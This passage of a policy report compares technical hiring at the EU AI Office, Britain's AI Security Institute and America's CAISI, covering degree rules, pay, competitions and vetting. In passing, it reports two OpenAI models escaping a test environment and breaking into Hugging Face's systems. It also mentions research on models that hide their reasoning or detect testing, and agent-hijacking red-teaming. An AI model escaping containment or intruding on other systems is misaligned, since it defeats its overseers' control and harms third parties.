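Group III offers a more promising route. It requires a secondary-school diploma that gives access to higher education and three years of appropriate experience, although the Commission can accept equivalent experience instead where the service needs it. The group's duties include technical tasks, so if the Commission classed some of the AI Office's engineering work in group III, it could lawfully hire experienced programmers without degrees.

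Their pay would not necessarily be much lower, because the two groups' pay scales overlap. Basic starting salaries run from about €3,480 to €5,700 a month in group III and from about €4,450 to €8,250 in group IV. However, the only group III job in the 2026 call is for a paralegal.

The Conditions also limit the risk of an unusual appointment. Group III and IV agents with a contract of at least a year spend their first nine months on probation, and the Commission must dismiss anyone whose work proves inadequate. A manager would learn much more about a programmer from nine months of observed work than from a diploma or a multiple-choice test.

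### The auditors' findings on EPSO

The European Court of Auditors examined EPSO's competitions from 2012 to 2018 and concluded that they worked fairly well for recruiting generalists but badly for recruiting specialists. It surveyed 471 managers at three EU institutions, and 58% replied. Of those, 88% were satisfied with the people they had hired from EPSO's lists. But the managers did not rate these recruits noticeably higher than temporary and contract staff, and they thought people hired by other routes had slightly more relevant experience.

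This is weak evidence about job performance, since the auditors collected opinions, and only about people who had been hired. Still, it gives no reason to think the AI Office gets worse staff by recruiting contract agents.

The specialist competitions had three main faults:

- **Cost.** For lists of up to 20 successful candidates, EPSO's direct costs averaged €14,165 for each name on the list. The institutions spent €7,444 when they ran their own procedures, partly because they had far fewer candidates to assess (66 on average, against EPSO's 533).
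- **Speed.** An EPSO competition took 13 months on average, while the institutions could finish their own procedures within eight. Counting the planning beforehand and the hiring afterwards, the whole process took between 14 months and more than four years.
- **Fit.** EPSO often began with general reasoning tests and examined specialist knowledge later, so a strong specialist could fail before anyone asked about their subject. The institutions usually did the opposite. In 19 of the 22 procedures that the auditors studied, they began by sifting CVs.

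The auditors acknowledged that many recruitment professionals consider reasoning tests among the best predictors of performance, but objected that EPSO also used them simply to reduce the number of candidates.

The auditors recommended a ten-month limit on competitions by the end of 2021 and a separate framework for specialists by early 2023. EPSO has since changed its selection process considerably. The 2026 exam for administrators has no assessment centre, the stage of interviews and group exercises that the auditors considered expensive and of little benefit in small competitions. Candidates can apply in any of the EU's 24 official languages, whereas parts of the old application form accepted only English, French or German.

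Competitions do not seem to have become faster. EPSO published the notice for the AD 5 exam in early February 2026 but planned to start the reasoning tests in October at the earliest. A second round of tests would follow, so it was almost certain to miss the ten-month target. The order of the tests has not changed either. In a later audit, the court found that the institutions relied too heavily on temporary staff. *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*, in The Brussels Times, gives the length of the competitions as one explanation. In 2023, temporary staff filled 20% of the permanent posts in the Commission's competition department, which, like the AI Office, investigates large technology companies.

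### Pay and the shortage of staff

The AI Office's salaries are good by most standards but not by those of the AI industry. According to examples on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a technologist with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner for one of the 2024 posts would take home about €4,180 a month. With more than five years' experience, that would rise to €4,670, and two children under six would add another €1,500.

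The Commission has some freedom to offer more. It can appoint the AI Office's contract agents at any grade in group IV, and the Conditions allow it to take the labour market into account. But new recruits must start on the lowest step of their grade, which caps basic starting pay at about €99,000 a year, well below the £145,000 that the British institute can offer. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be considered good "in almost any other sector".

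The six-year limit on contracts may also deter applicants. Someone who joins the AI Office as a contract agent in January 2027 can keep that status only until January 2033, when they would be among its most experienced staff. After three years they can enter internal competitions for permanent posts, but contract agents can receive no more than 5% of the appointments to the relevant groups each year.

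In autumn 2025, according to Transformer, the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. It had more than 140 in mid-2026, so it appears to have fallen short of this plan. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the mid-2026 figure in reply to a Polish member who had asked, after the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. As Pisonero Hernández reported, she added that most of the 40-odd people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency also provided support. Stan counted 36 people in the unit at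 the end of July. The figures may differ because of their dates or counting methods, but both are small for a team that must examine the most advanced models of every major developer. Days before the office's new powers took effect, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The office has nevertheless attracted some strong researchers. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and Transformer names safety staff who came from Oxford, Google and the British institute. It had more trouble filling senior posts. In the office's first months, Petropoulos and Reddel argued that the lead scientific adviser would strongly influence its hiring, and that without a respected scientist in the post it would struggle to attract others. The Commission took applications until December 2024, but the post was still empty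 in autumn 2025, as was that of head of the safety unit.

The degree rules cannot explain those two vacancies, since the scientists Petropoulos and Reddel had in mind would easily meet the requirements. The pay, delays and shortage of European experts that Transformer described are more likely causes.

### Outside experts and the prospects for reform

The AI Office can also consult outside scientists. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the office to a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level. Article 68 of the Act requires the Commission to choose people with up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI. They must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The article does not mention a degree, although the Commission may consider one when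 it judges expertise. The independence requirement probably excludes more experts than a degree requirement would, because so many work for AI companies.

The staff rules may face pressure to change. The Commission is due to complete a large review of its organisation by the end of 2026, 25 years after its last major civil-service reform, according to Encompass' *Reforming the European Commission’s civil service as a case of institutional adaptation*. An outside group led by Catherine Day, a former head of the Commission's civil service, published its advice on 26 October. It urged the Commission to appoint AI officers by mid-2027 and to let two or three departments test new ways of working by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). These proposals aim to modernise the administration and would not change the qualifications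 AI researchers need.

The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the staff rules to change Article 82, and staff representatives are wary of reopening them. In November 2025 the union Renouveau & Démocratie (2025) complained that the Commission had promised only orally to leave the rules alone. Press reports that Day had questioned whether civil-service jobs should be permanent also alarmed the union. If the Commission keeps its promise, the prospects of technologists without degrees will depend on how generously it interprets "equivalent" training, or on whether it opens technical jobs in group III.

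## Britain's AI Security Institute: grades, pay allowances and skills tests

Britain has no counterpart to Article 82. The civil service's recruitment principles let each department decide what a job requires, so UK AISI did not need a change in the law to stop asking for degrees. Pay and hiring speed were harder to fix. The institute has relied on a special allowance to raise pay and on exceptions to the usual rules on competitive recruitment to hire faster.

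### Grades and the merit rule

The British civil service ranks its staff by grade. The middle grades, from lowest to highest, are Executive Officer, Higher Executive Officer, Senior Executive Officer, Grade 7 and Grade 6. Above them is the senior civil service, where directors are in Pay Band 2 and directors general, who run large parts of a ministry, are in Pay Band 3. A programmer who wants to earn much more normally has to be promoted into management.

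Even the most senior jobs pay modestly by the standards of AI companies. *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (Civil Service World) describes a Pay Band 2 job, and *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (Dunton) describes one in Pay Band 3.

Departments must appoint on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's chief executive traces this rule to the Northcote-Trevelyan Report of 1854 (Owen, in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*). An independent commissioner chairs the competitions for the most senior jobs from start to finish. Departments run the rest themselves, and the Commission audits them.

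### A salary in two parts

UK AISI pays technical staff above the civil-service scale by adding a "technical talent allowance" to a base salary set at civil-service rates. The allowance brings their total pay closer to what they could earn elsewhere. Staff receive it in their ordinary pay and can spend it as they like, according to the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

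In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute advertised for a research scientist at £85,000 to £135,000, made up of a base salary and an allowance. The base ran from £42,495 at the institute's Level 4 to £68,770 at its Level 6, and the allowance ran from £42,505 to £66,230. For someone on the lowest salary, the allowance doubled their pay.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an advert that closed on 30 August 2026, gives more recent figures:

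| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

Total pay for Levels 4 to 6 is the same as in 2024, because allowances have fallen by as much as base salaries have risen. Between an advert that closed in June 2026 and this one, the Level 4 base rose by £3,160 and the allowance fell by the same amount. A higher base does increase the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of the base salary and excludes the allowance. For someone on £85,000 in total, the contribution is about £13,700 a year, compared with about £24,600 if the allowance counted.

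Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the institute can pay an expert more without raising the civil-service part of their pay. Even a Level 5 engineer, whose base is below £62,000, earns more in total than the £97,000 Owen gave in 2024 as the minimum for Pay Band 2.

The gap is wider at the top, where in mid-2026 the institute offered £230,000 to £240,000 for a chief research officer (AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*) but £100,000 to £162,500 for a director (AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*). Policy salaries are much closer to the ordinary scale. The institute advertised its strategy lead post at £54,415, less than the lowest technical salary in the table.

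### Tests and interviews

Applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short written statement. They then complete one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including a conversation with the institute's leaders. Applicants for other posts send a CV and have two to four interviews, sometimes with a presentation or a take-home task.

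The AI Security Institute's non-technical interviews follow civil-service requirements, but the institute does not require rigid formats such as STAR, in which candidates describe a situation, their task, their action and the result. This helps outsiders who have never practised the format. But for its strategy lead, the institute wanted a "deep understanding of how Whitehall works", and preferably experience in a minister's or permanent secretary's private office. A community-trained researcher might well find that job harder to get than a research post.

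The technical tests resemble the work. Applicants for the programme manager's job did a take-home exercise in managing a research programme, then discussed it with someone already doing the same job at the institute. The discussion presumably makes it harder for applicants to pass off another person's or a chatbot's answer as their own.

In 2024, applicants for research scientist roles could face six hiring stages, beginning with a coding test due within 72 hours, and some 2026 adverts also list six. According to the Civil Service Commission, these candidates were used to a hiring process that took a single week. Few people could probably complete six stages in that time.

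### What the adverts require

Four technical adverts from 2024 to 2026 show how the institute describes the people it wants:

| Post and date | Formal education | Evidence of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientist, August 2024 | "PhD or equivalent research experience" | Research on machine learning or a relevant subject |
| Research scientist, April 2026 | None mentioned | Peer-reviewed publications, technical reports or "equivalent outputs" |
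| Research engineer or scientist, June 2026 | None mentioned | Technical publications, blog posts or other public work |
| Technical programme manager, August 2026 | None mentioned | A record of delivering technical programmes |

None of the four requires a degree. Even in 2024, the institute wanted candidates to have only "some" of the items on a list that included a doctorate, and it accepted equivalent research experience in place of the doctorate.

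The standard of work is still high. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* lists "evidence of research excellence" and a demonstrated ability to design and carry out original research among its essential criteria. A candidate without a doctorate can meet these criteria, but someone who has just finished an introductory course probably cannot.

The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, is for a team that studies whether people can still monitor models that hide their reasoning or recognise when they are being tested. It lists training "through the MATS program or similar" as a useful signal for research scientists, though not a requirement. A government employer has therefore begun to recognise one of the AI safety community's informal credentials. Applicants must also be able to direct AI agents and check their work, which few people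 could have learned from a degree they finished several years ago.

### "Not fair and open"

The 2024 advert gave the contract type as "Temporary (not fair and open)", followed by "Loan" and "Secondment". "Not fair and open" means that the law allowed the institute to fill the job without the usual full competition. Anyone could read the advert and apply, but under this exception the institute could offer only 12 to 24 months' work. Existing civil servants could come on loan from their departments, and staff of certain other public bodies could come on secondment, keeping their old employer while working at the institute.

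The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds of exception. UK AISI has made heavy use of the first, which covers temporary appointments. A department can usually approve these itself, but it needs the Commission's permission if the job is in Pay Band 2 or above, or if the salary reaches that band's minimum. According to Owen, appointments of more than two years also need permission.

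The test counts pay as well as rank, so UK AISI's allowance pushes ordinary engineers over the threshold. The safeguard therefore applies to them as well as to directors, and asking permission for each engineer would have been slow. In response, the Civil Service Commission piloted "class approvals", which give a department permission to make several appointments of a defined kind before it has chosen the people. UK AISI had to hire only for certain types of role, hold technical and behavioural interviews, and report regularly on its appointments. The Commission later expanded the pilot and extended the approach to other organisations.

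The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments for the six months to September 2025. UK AISI made 15 of them, including its head of alignment, several engineers and a data scientist. All 15 were 24-month temporary appointments. The other 18 were secondments in other teams and departments, which may have held full competitions for them anyway.

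The institute also recruits in the normal way. Its April 2026 advert for research scientists promised a fair and open competition and listed all the interview criteria. But the department could not sponsor visas through that campaign, which made it more restrictive in that respect than some of the institute's other recruitment.

### Speed against open competition

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) told the Commission that the exceptions were needed because the team had to start work quickly and the rest of government lacked the necessary skills. Owen compares this with hiring statisticians for the census, but adds that in AI the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" at all. Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, said the arrangement let the institute compete for "highly technical, globally sought-after talent". However, Leung and the Commission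 designed the arrangement, and the Commission's account does not compare these recruits with people hired through open competition.

The main objection is that an employer that can hire without a competition will tend to consider people it already knows. In an advert for a deputy director, AISI mentions a specialist team that "proactively sources and recruits" staff. Headhunters can reach people who would never look at a government jobs site, but they can also keep returning to the small circle in London and San Francisco that Ford criticised. Several rounds of interviews should keep incompetent acquaintances from getting a job, though they don't help a better candidate whom nobody approached.

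Exceptions were already under scrutiny for other reasons. In 2024, DSIT used the same exception to appoint a director general, and a member of the public requested the correspondence under freedom-of-information law. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to another request reported 16 appointments by exception that July and August. The department called this a typical number and said many of its recent exceptions were for UK AISI's technical staff.

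The Commission then reviewed the exceptions that departments across the civil service had approved for themselves in those two months. It was largely satisfied with their procedures but wanted clearer justifications and stronger internal challenge. When it checked again from December 2025, about half the organisations had fully carried out its recommendations and the rest had partly done so. The Civil Service Commission (2024) did not reopen any individual appointment, so its review does not show whether the best people got the jobs.

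The safeguards are weakest for junior posts. The Commission publishes only the exceptions it approves at or above the Pay Band 2 threshold. The June 2026 research job would probably pay £85,000 to £95,000, just below that threshold. If the institute filled such a post by exception, DSIT could approve the appointment itself, and outsiders would struggle to learn who got the job or why. Newer researchers are likely to apply at this level, so they would be harmed most if personal networks decided who gets considered.

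### The institute in late 2026

Measured by staff numbers, the model has worked. UK AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count attracting talent despite lower salaries among the institute's main achievements. They also call the technical staff its "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them, for example by making the institute a research funder or putting it in charge of introducing AI across the public sector.

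In September 2026, the White House asked AI companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. A longer interruption could also hurt recruitment, since early access to models is one of the benefits the institute offers recruits.

Keeping senior people has been harder. The careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as the former research director, although Irving was still advising a research team in mid-2026. Leung stepped down as full-time chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

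The institute's director has also changed. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved to a higher post in DSIT in 2025, and Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, who signed a public letter to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In October, it was still inviting people to express interest in becoming research director.

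Ilott's promotion and Leung's personal reasons have no obvious connection with the hiring rules. But if respected scientists attract others, as Petropoulos and Reddel argued about the EU's AI Office, senior vacancies may make it harder to recruit more junior staff.

In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister how Matt Clifford could take a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public research funder. She did not mention UK AISI's recruitment, but she raised a similar worry about how closely government and the AI companies are connected. The Public Accounts Committee has pressed the government on the wider shortage of digital skills. DSIT's answer, in the committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), includes 2,000 apprenticeships by 2030, which may do little for a team that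 needs experienced AI researchers.

The Civil Service Commission recorded 234 breaches of its recruitment principles across the civil service in 2024–25, up from 71 the year before. It rated six of 39 organisations as needing improvement, according to Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?* These totals do not include separate figures for UK AISI.

The temporary contracts may be a more immediate difficulty. Most of the 15 people on the Commission's 2025 list will finish their 24 months in 2027. To keep them, the institute will have to get the Commission's approval for longer terms or persuade them to enter an open competition for jobs they already do.

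## The United States: how the job category decides whether a degree is needed

The US federal government sorts its jobs into hundreds of categories, each with its own rule about degrees. This system falls between that of the EU, where a single article of the staff rules sets the minimum education for all the AI Office's technologists, and that of Britain, where departments decide job by job. NIST has put similar AI testing jobs in different categories, so a self-taught programmer can apply for some of them but not others. NIST wrote the testing centre's adverts discussed here before the centre, then called CAISI, was renamed in 2026.

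### Grades, pay bands and series

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with grades from GS-1 to GS-15. NIST has its own system, which ties pay to performance and groups the grades into wider bands. Scientists and engineers are in bands whose names begin with ZP. To enter a band, an applicant normally needs a year of "specialized experience" at the level below, which is GS-9 for ZP-III, GS-12 for ZP-IV and GS-14 for ZP-V.

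The experience can come from outside government. NIST gives credit for private, unpaid and volunteer work, so a researcher at a non-profit can meet the GS-12 requirement if NIST judges the work equally demanding. NIST's *AI Standards Architect* (2026) advertised a CAISI job in ZP-III or ZP-IV with a salary between $85,447 and $187,093 a year.

A job's grade or band sets its level, and its occupational series, a four-digit category, identifies the type of work. There are 604 series, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, writes a qualification standard for each. According to OPM's *Qualifications, Assessment, and Hiring Policy Frequently Asked Questions*, an agency first classifies a job and must then use the standard for that series. The agency therefore settles whether a degree is necessary before anyone applies.

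Two series matter most for AI testing. OPM treats Series 2210, information technology (IT) management, as administrative work and does not require a degree for it. It treats Series 1550, computer science, as a profession and requires at least a bachelor's degree.

### What each series demands

CAISI advertised for a "member of technical staff" in series 2210. The recruit would test American and foreign models, track the progress of AI and build software for experiments. "Education cannot be used to qualify for this position," NIST told applicants. Applicants needed a year of experience in machine learning or software engineering, at GS-12 level for a ZP-IV post or GS-14 level for a ZP-V post. They also had to show attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving through IT-related work or intensive training.

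A person without a degree could therefore apply, but a doctorate could not replace the required year of experience. A new doctoral graduate would have had to persuade NIST that their doctoral research counted as experience.

For series 1550, applicants need a bachelor's degree in computer science, or a degree in another subject with 30 semester hours (about ten courses) of mathematics, statistics and computer science. At least half of those hours must be in mathematics and statistics, including calculus. Applicants must also send transcripts. At ZP-III, three years of study towards a doctorate can replace the year of experience. New doctorate holders therefore qualify more easily under series 1550, while experienced people without a degree qualify more easily under series 2210.

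### Two adverts for similar work

The closest match is between a job at CAISI, which is part of NIST, and one in NIST's Information Access Division. USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, listed the CAISI job, and NIST described the other as "Search and AI Evaluations technical expert".

| | CAISI | Information Access Division |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 2210 | 1550 |
| Main work | Designing evaluations of AI systems in real use; improving benchmarks, red-teaming and automated scoring | Testing generative AI; designing scoring methods; building web tools for the tests |
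| Minimum experience | One year at GS-12 level | One year at GS-12 level |
| Minimum education | None | Bachelor's degree with the required mathematics and computing |

The differences between the two jobs do not seem to explain why only one should require calculus. The Information Access Division wanted someone who could lead publications and build web applications, which many people do without a degree, while CAISI put more weight on testing systems in workplaces.

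Suppose three people have each spent two years testing AI models at a non-profit, and their experience meets both descriptions. They differ only in their education:

| Applicant's education | CAISI job | Information Access Division job |
|---|---|---|
| Left university without a degree | Eligible | Not eligible |
| Bachelor's in history, with no mathematics or computing | Eligible | Not eligible |
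| Bachelor's in physics, with the required courses | Eligible | Eligible |

The history graduate has a degree but is in the same position as the person who dropped out.

CAISI also used both series across its own teams. Its Agent Security team wanted people to find weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them, for example by hijacking an AI agent. NIST put these jobs in series 2210 and accepted expertise in any one of three areas: AI software, machine learning research, or cybersecurity. The Cyber team wanted an expert in offensive hacking to help measure how well models could carry out attacks. NIST put that job in series 1550, so applicants needed a degree. They also needed a current top-level security clearance. A skilled hacker without a degree could therefore have applied to the Agent Security team but not to the Cyber team.

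### How much choice the agency has

NIST cannot waive the standard for a series, but it has some influence over which series applies because it writes the job descriptions. OPM's *Computer Science Series 1550* defines that series as professional work that applies or researches computer science methods. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* gives CAISI's AI research scientist the official title of IT specialist, which belongs to series 2210, although the job would seem to fit 1550. The standards architect, who would draft guidelines and negotiate with standards bodies, was in series 1550 and needed a degree.

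Whether a job requires a degree therefore does not depend on how scientific the work is. CAISI may have preferred series 2210 because it widened the pool of applicants, although its reasons could have been administrative.

Other series fall between these two:

| Series | Example | Minimum education |
|---|---|---|
| 2210, IT management | CAISI member of technical staff | None |
| 0101, social science | CAISI partnerships manager | A relevant degree, four years of appropriate experience, or a mixture |
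| 0401, biology | CAISI biologist | A relevant degree, or equivalent courses plus experience or more education |
| 1560, data science | – | A relevant degree, or 30 semester hours of courses plus experience or more education |
| 1550, computer science | CAISI cyber expert | A bachelor's degree with the required courses |

The wording of the adverts can mislead applicants. In the partnerships manager advert, NIST listed a degree as one way to meet the basic requirements, then stated further down that education could not be used to qualify. The second statement looks like standard text and presumably means only that a degree cannot replace the specialised experience. A quick reader could easily conclude that degrees were irrelevant, or that they themselves were ineligible.

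### Publications in place of degrees

Some of the series 2210 jobs were formally open to people without degrees but had other restrictive requirements. NIST required applicants for CAISI's research scientist job to have "a track record of authorship on high-quality, peer-reviewed research". Britain's institute accepted technical reports or equivalent work for a similar post. A community-trained researcher could meet the American requirement by publishing at a mainstream conference, but not by writing a widely read blog post.

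The experience requirements were higher still for a job testing AI models that design proteins and other biological molecules. NIST gave "numerous relevant scientific publications" as an example of suitable experience at ZP-IV. At ZP-V, the examples included highly cited publications and a widely used benchmark or model. Few people build such a record without a doctorate, because most of the laboratories and supervisors are in universities. Removing the degree requirement therefore probably makes little difference to who gets this job, but it makes much more difference in Agent Security, where an applicant could qualify by building good software.

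### Direct-hire authority

CAISI recruited under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency fill jobs in shortage occupations without ranking the applicants or giving preference to military veterans. NIST justified this by citing a "severe shortage of candidates". NIST refers everyone who meets the minimum qualifications to the hiring manager. Federal employees who have lost their jobs still get priority if they score at least 85 in an assessment of their qualifications.

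Direct-hire authority does not remove the degree requirement. Applicants for the cyber job, which was a direct hire, still needed a bachelor's degree. The authority lets an American manager choose among eligible applicants without following a ranking, whereas a British panel in a full competition has to follow one. This could help an unconventional candidate whose talent a scoring system would miss, but it could equally help a friend of the manager. Defenders of formal requirements would worry about such favoritism, especially after the dispute over how the Commerce Department chose Paul Christiano.

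Applicants send a résumé of at most two pages, and NIST ignores anything beyond that. They must give the dates and hours worked for each period of experience. These rules suit someone with one long job better than someone who has moved between fellowships and short grants. A three-month fellowship covers only about a quarter of the required 52 weeks, so its graduates would need to add other work at the right level and describe all of it within the two pages.

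Applicants may also answer four unscored essay questions, but they must certify that they answered in their own words, without help from a consultant or a chatbot.

These jobs are less secure than many people expect federal jobs to be. CAISI's appointments can be extended to four years without another competition. The first year may be a trial. If so, the employee must leave when it ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The agency can consider its own needs as well as the employee's performance, so good work does not guarantee a second year. In the EU's AI Office, by contrast, recruits stay after probation unless their work is inadequate.

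### What skills-based hiring law has changed

Both parties' administrations have tried to make federal hiring depend less on degrees. In June 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13932, which directed agencies to rely less on education and more on tests of competence. The Chance to Compete Act of 2024 put many of these reforms into law, requiring agencies to assess skills and encouraging them to involve subject-matter experts. An order of January 2025 led to that year's Merit Hiring Plan, which introduced the two-page résumé and the essay questions.

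The largest change for technologists came in April 2026, when OPM issued a new standard for series 2210. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards* (2026) reported that the new standards for technology employees contained no degree requirements. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old standard already let people qualify through experience. CAISI's adverts list the four general competencies of the old standard, so the centre seems to have been recruiting people without degrees before the reform.

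The new standard may matter more for the one-year experience requirement. OPM's *Competency-Based Qualification Standard for the Information Technology Management Series, 2210* says that applicants normally gain the necessary skills through a year of work at the next lower grade, but that these "may now be obtained through other means". Someone with only six months of relevant work could therefore qualify by doing well in an assessment. Agencies can also accept a strong record of achievement and publications if at least two qualified people verify it.

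OPM rates competencies from 1 (awareness) to 5 (expert). At GS-12, an applicant needs level 4 in customer service but only level 3 in technical competence. Those priorities are odd for someone who will test AI models. Agencies can correct this by adding their own technical requirements, and may let strength in one area make up for weakness in another.

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, sets out the reasoning in *Merit Matters* (Kupor, 2026). He starts from the "sheepskin effect", in which people who finish a four-year degree earn significantly more than people who leave just before the end, although both have learned nearly the same amount. Kupor infers that employers use the certificate as a shortcut because "Hiring is hard and people are lazy!" But such a shortcut can still sort applicants well, as in Spence's model. The sheepskin effect shows that employers reward the certificate, but not whether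 they would choose better people without it.

Kupor's argument about pay is stronger. Agencies have used degrees and years of service to set pay grades, so they have often had to offer salaries well below what ability would justify to skilled programmers who had neither. A centre competing with AI companies could lose candidates this way even when the job does not require a degree.

Kupor writes that under the new approach, an applicant for a programming job will take a coding test instead of ticking a box to claim expertise. CAISI's adverts describe a review of the résumé, an optional cover letter and supporting documents, but no such test, though managers may well have tested candidates later. Britain's institute used skills tests, so its hiring was closer to Kupor's ideal.

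Series 1550 has not yet changed. OPM's *Competency-Based Qualification Standard Information Technology Management Series, 2210*, a set of questions and answers about the new standard, still gives computer science as an example of a series that requires minimum college coursework. *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series* (Hinton, 2026) listed 115 little-used or outdated series for merging, but computer science was not among them. Kupor intends to rewrite all 604 series, and OPM expects to keep publishing new standards until September 2027. Until OPM replaces the standard for series 1550, the cyber job would still require a degree.

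### Unstable jobs and a closed door

A fair eligibility rule does little for applicants if the jobs are cut. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two of a job, across the government, including some at NIST. The centre was still new, so many of its employees were presumably on probation. Anyone deciding whether to leave a secure post for CAISI's trial year would have had good reason to consider these dismissals.

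Recruitment then resumed. In March 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) described a centre that was expanding to carry out 17 tasks from the White House's AI plan. It was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, hackers and biologists, and would take them as federal employees, guest researchers or partners from non-profits. Less than seven months later, NIST reported on its careers page that none of the centre's teams was hiring, but still described the 17 tasks as "as important as ever".

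That page also mentions that the Applied Systems team takes part in the NRC Research Associateship Program, which places scientists in government laboratories. The National Academies run the programme, with application rounds in February and August, and NIST's associateships are for people who have recently finished a doctorate. The same team had advertised for a research scientist without requiring any degree. With ordinary recruitment closed, the associateship is the remaining route into the team, and a community-trained researcher without a doctorate cannot use it.

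Besides the testing job in its Information Access Division, NIST has advertised for someone to lead its work on AI standards (NIST) and for a senior AI researcher (USAJOBS). The two other jobs both required a bachelor's degree.

Congress may eventually create many more posts. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each set up an AI regulator within the Department of Commerce, though none is law yet, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The regulator would probably have to assign each evaluator's job to an existing series unless Congress gave it special hiring powers. Under today's standards, experienced people without degrees could qualify for jobs in series 2210 but not in series 1550, which covers computer scientists. But most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would not take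 effect for 18 months, so if Congress passed it in 2027 and OPM kept to its timetable, the rule for computer scientists might change before the first evaluators started work.

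## Security vetting, nationality and residence

In June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for someone to study how AI could help hackers. Applicants did not need a degree if they had relevant certificates or practical experience. But they had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, the most thorough of Britain's main security clearances, and to state their nationality at birth, their birthplace and where they had lived for the previous ten years. A professor who had moved to Britain in 2022 could therefore have found it harder to qualify than a self-taught hacker who had always lived there.

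### Why testers need access to secrets

The American testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do, not just how reliably it refuses. A copy of such a model would be very useful to a criminal or a hostile state.

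An unreleased model is a company secret but not necessarily a state secret. Testers need classified material when they compare a model's answers with what governments know about weapons or foreign hackers. The centre's agreements with developers therefore allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies take part.

UK AISI sets vetting requirements post by post, and some posts need none, according to AISI's *Careers*. The leaders of its research teams must obtain and maintain Security Check clearance, the middle level, to keep their jobs (AISI's *Workstream Lead*). AISI's *Research Scientist*, an advert for a team that forecasts AI progress and briefs senior officials, asks for the same clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting. That team mostly reads, interviews people and analyses data, so the requirement probably has more to do with the government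 information its members see than with dangerous models.

### The British levels

The government's guide to clearance levels, *National security vetting*, describes a baseline check for everyone with access to government assets, and several levels of clearance above it. Four of these matter most here. The residence periods in the table are the ones UK AISI gives to applicants.

| Level | What it gives access to | What officials check | Usual UK residence |
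|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline check | Ordinary government material | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | No set period |
| Counter Terrorist Check | Material useful to terrorists, some sensitive sites, public figures at risk | The above, plus a security questionnaire, all convictions and the records of MI5, the domestic security service | At least 2 years |
| Security Check | Regular access to SECRET material, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | The above, plus credit history | At least 2 years |
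| Developed Vetting | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | The above, plus a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | At least 10 years |

Residence matters because officials rely largely on British records. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) gives a range of 3 to 10 years of residence. The lower end is slightly stricter than UK AISI's, but the document adds that a shorter stay is "not necessarily a bar". Decision-makers have to consider what they can check. The Turing Institute told applicants that some of its defence posts count residence in any NATO country, which would help a researcher who had spent years in California.

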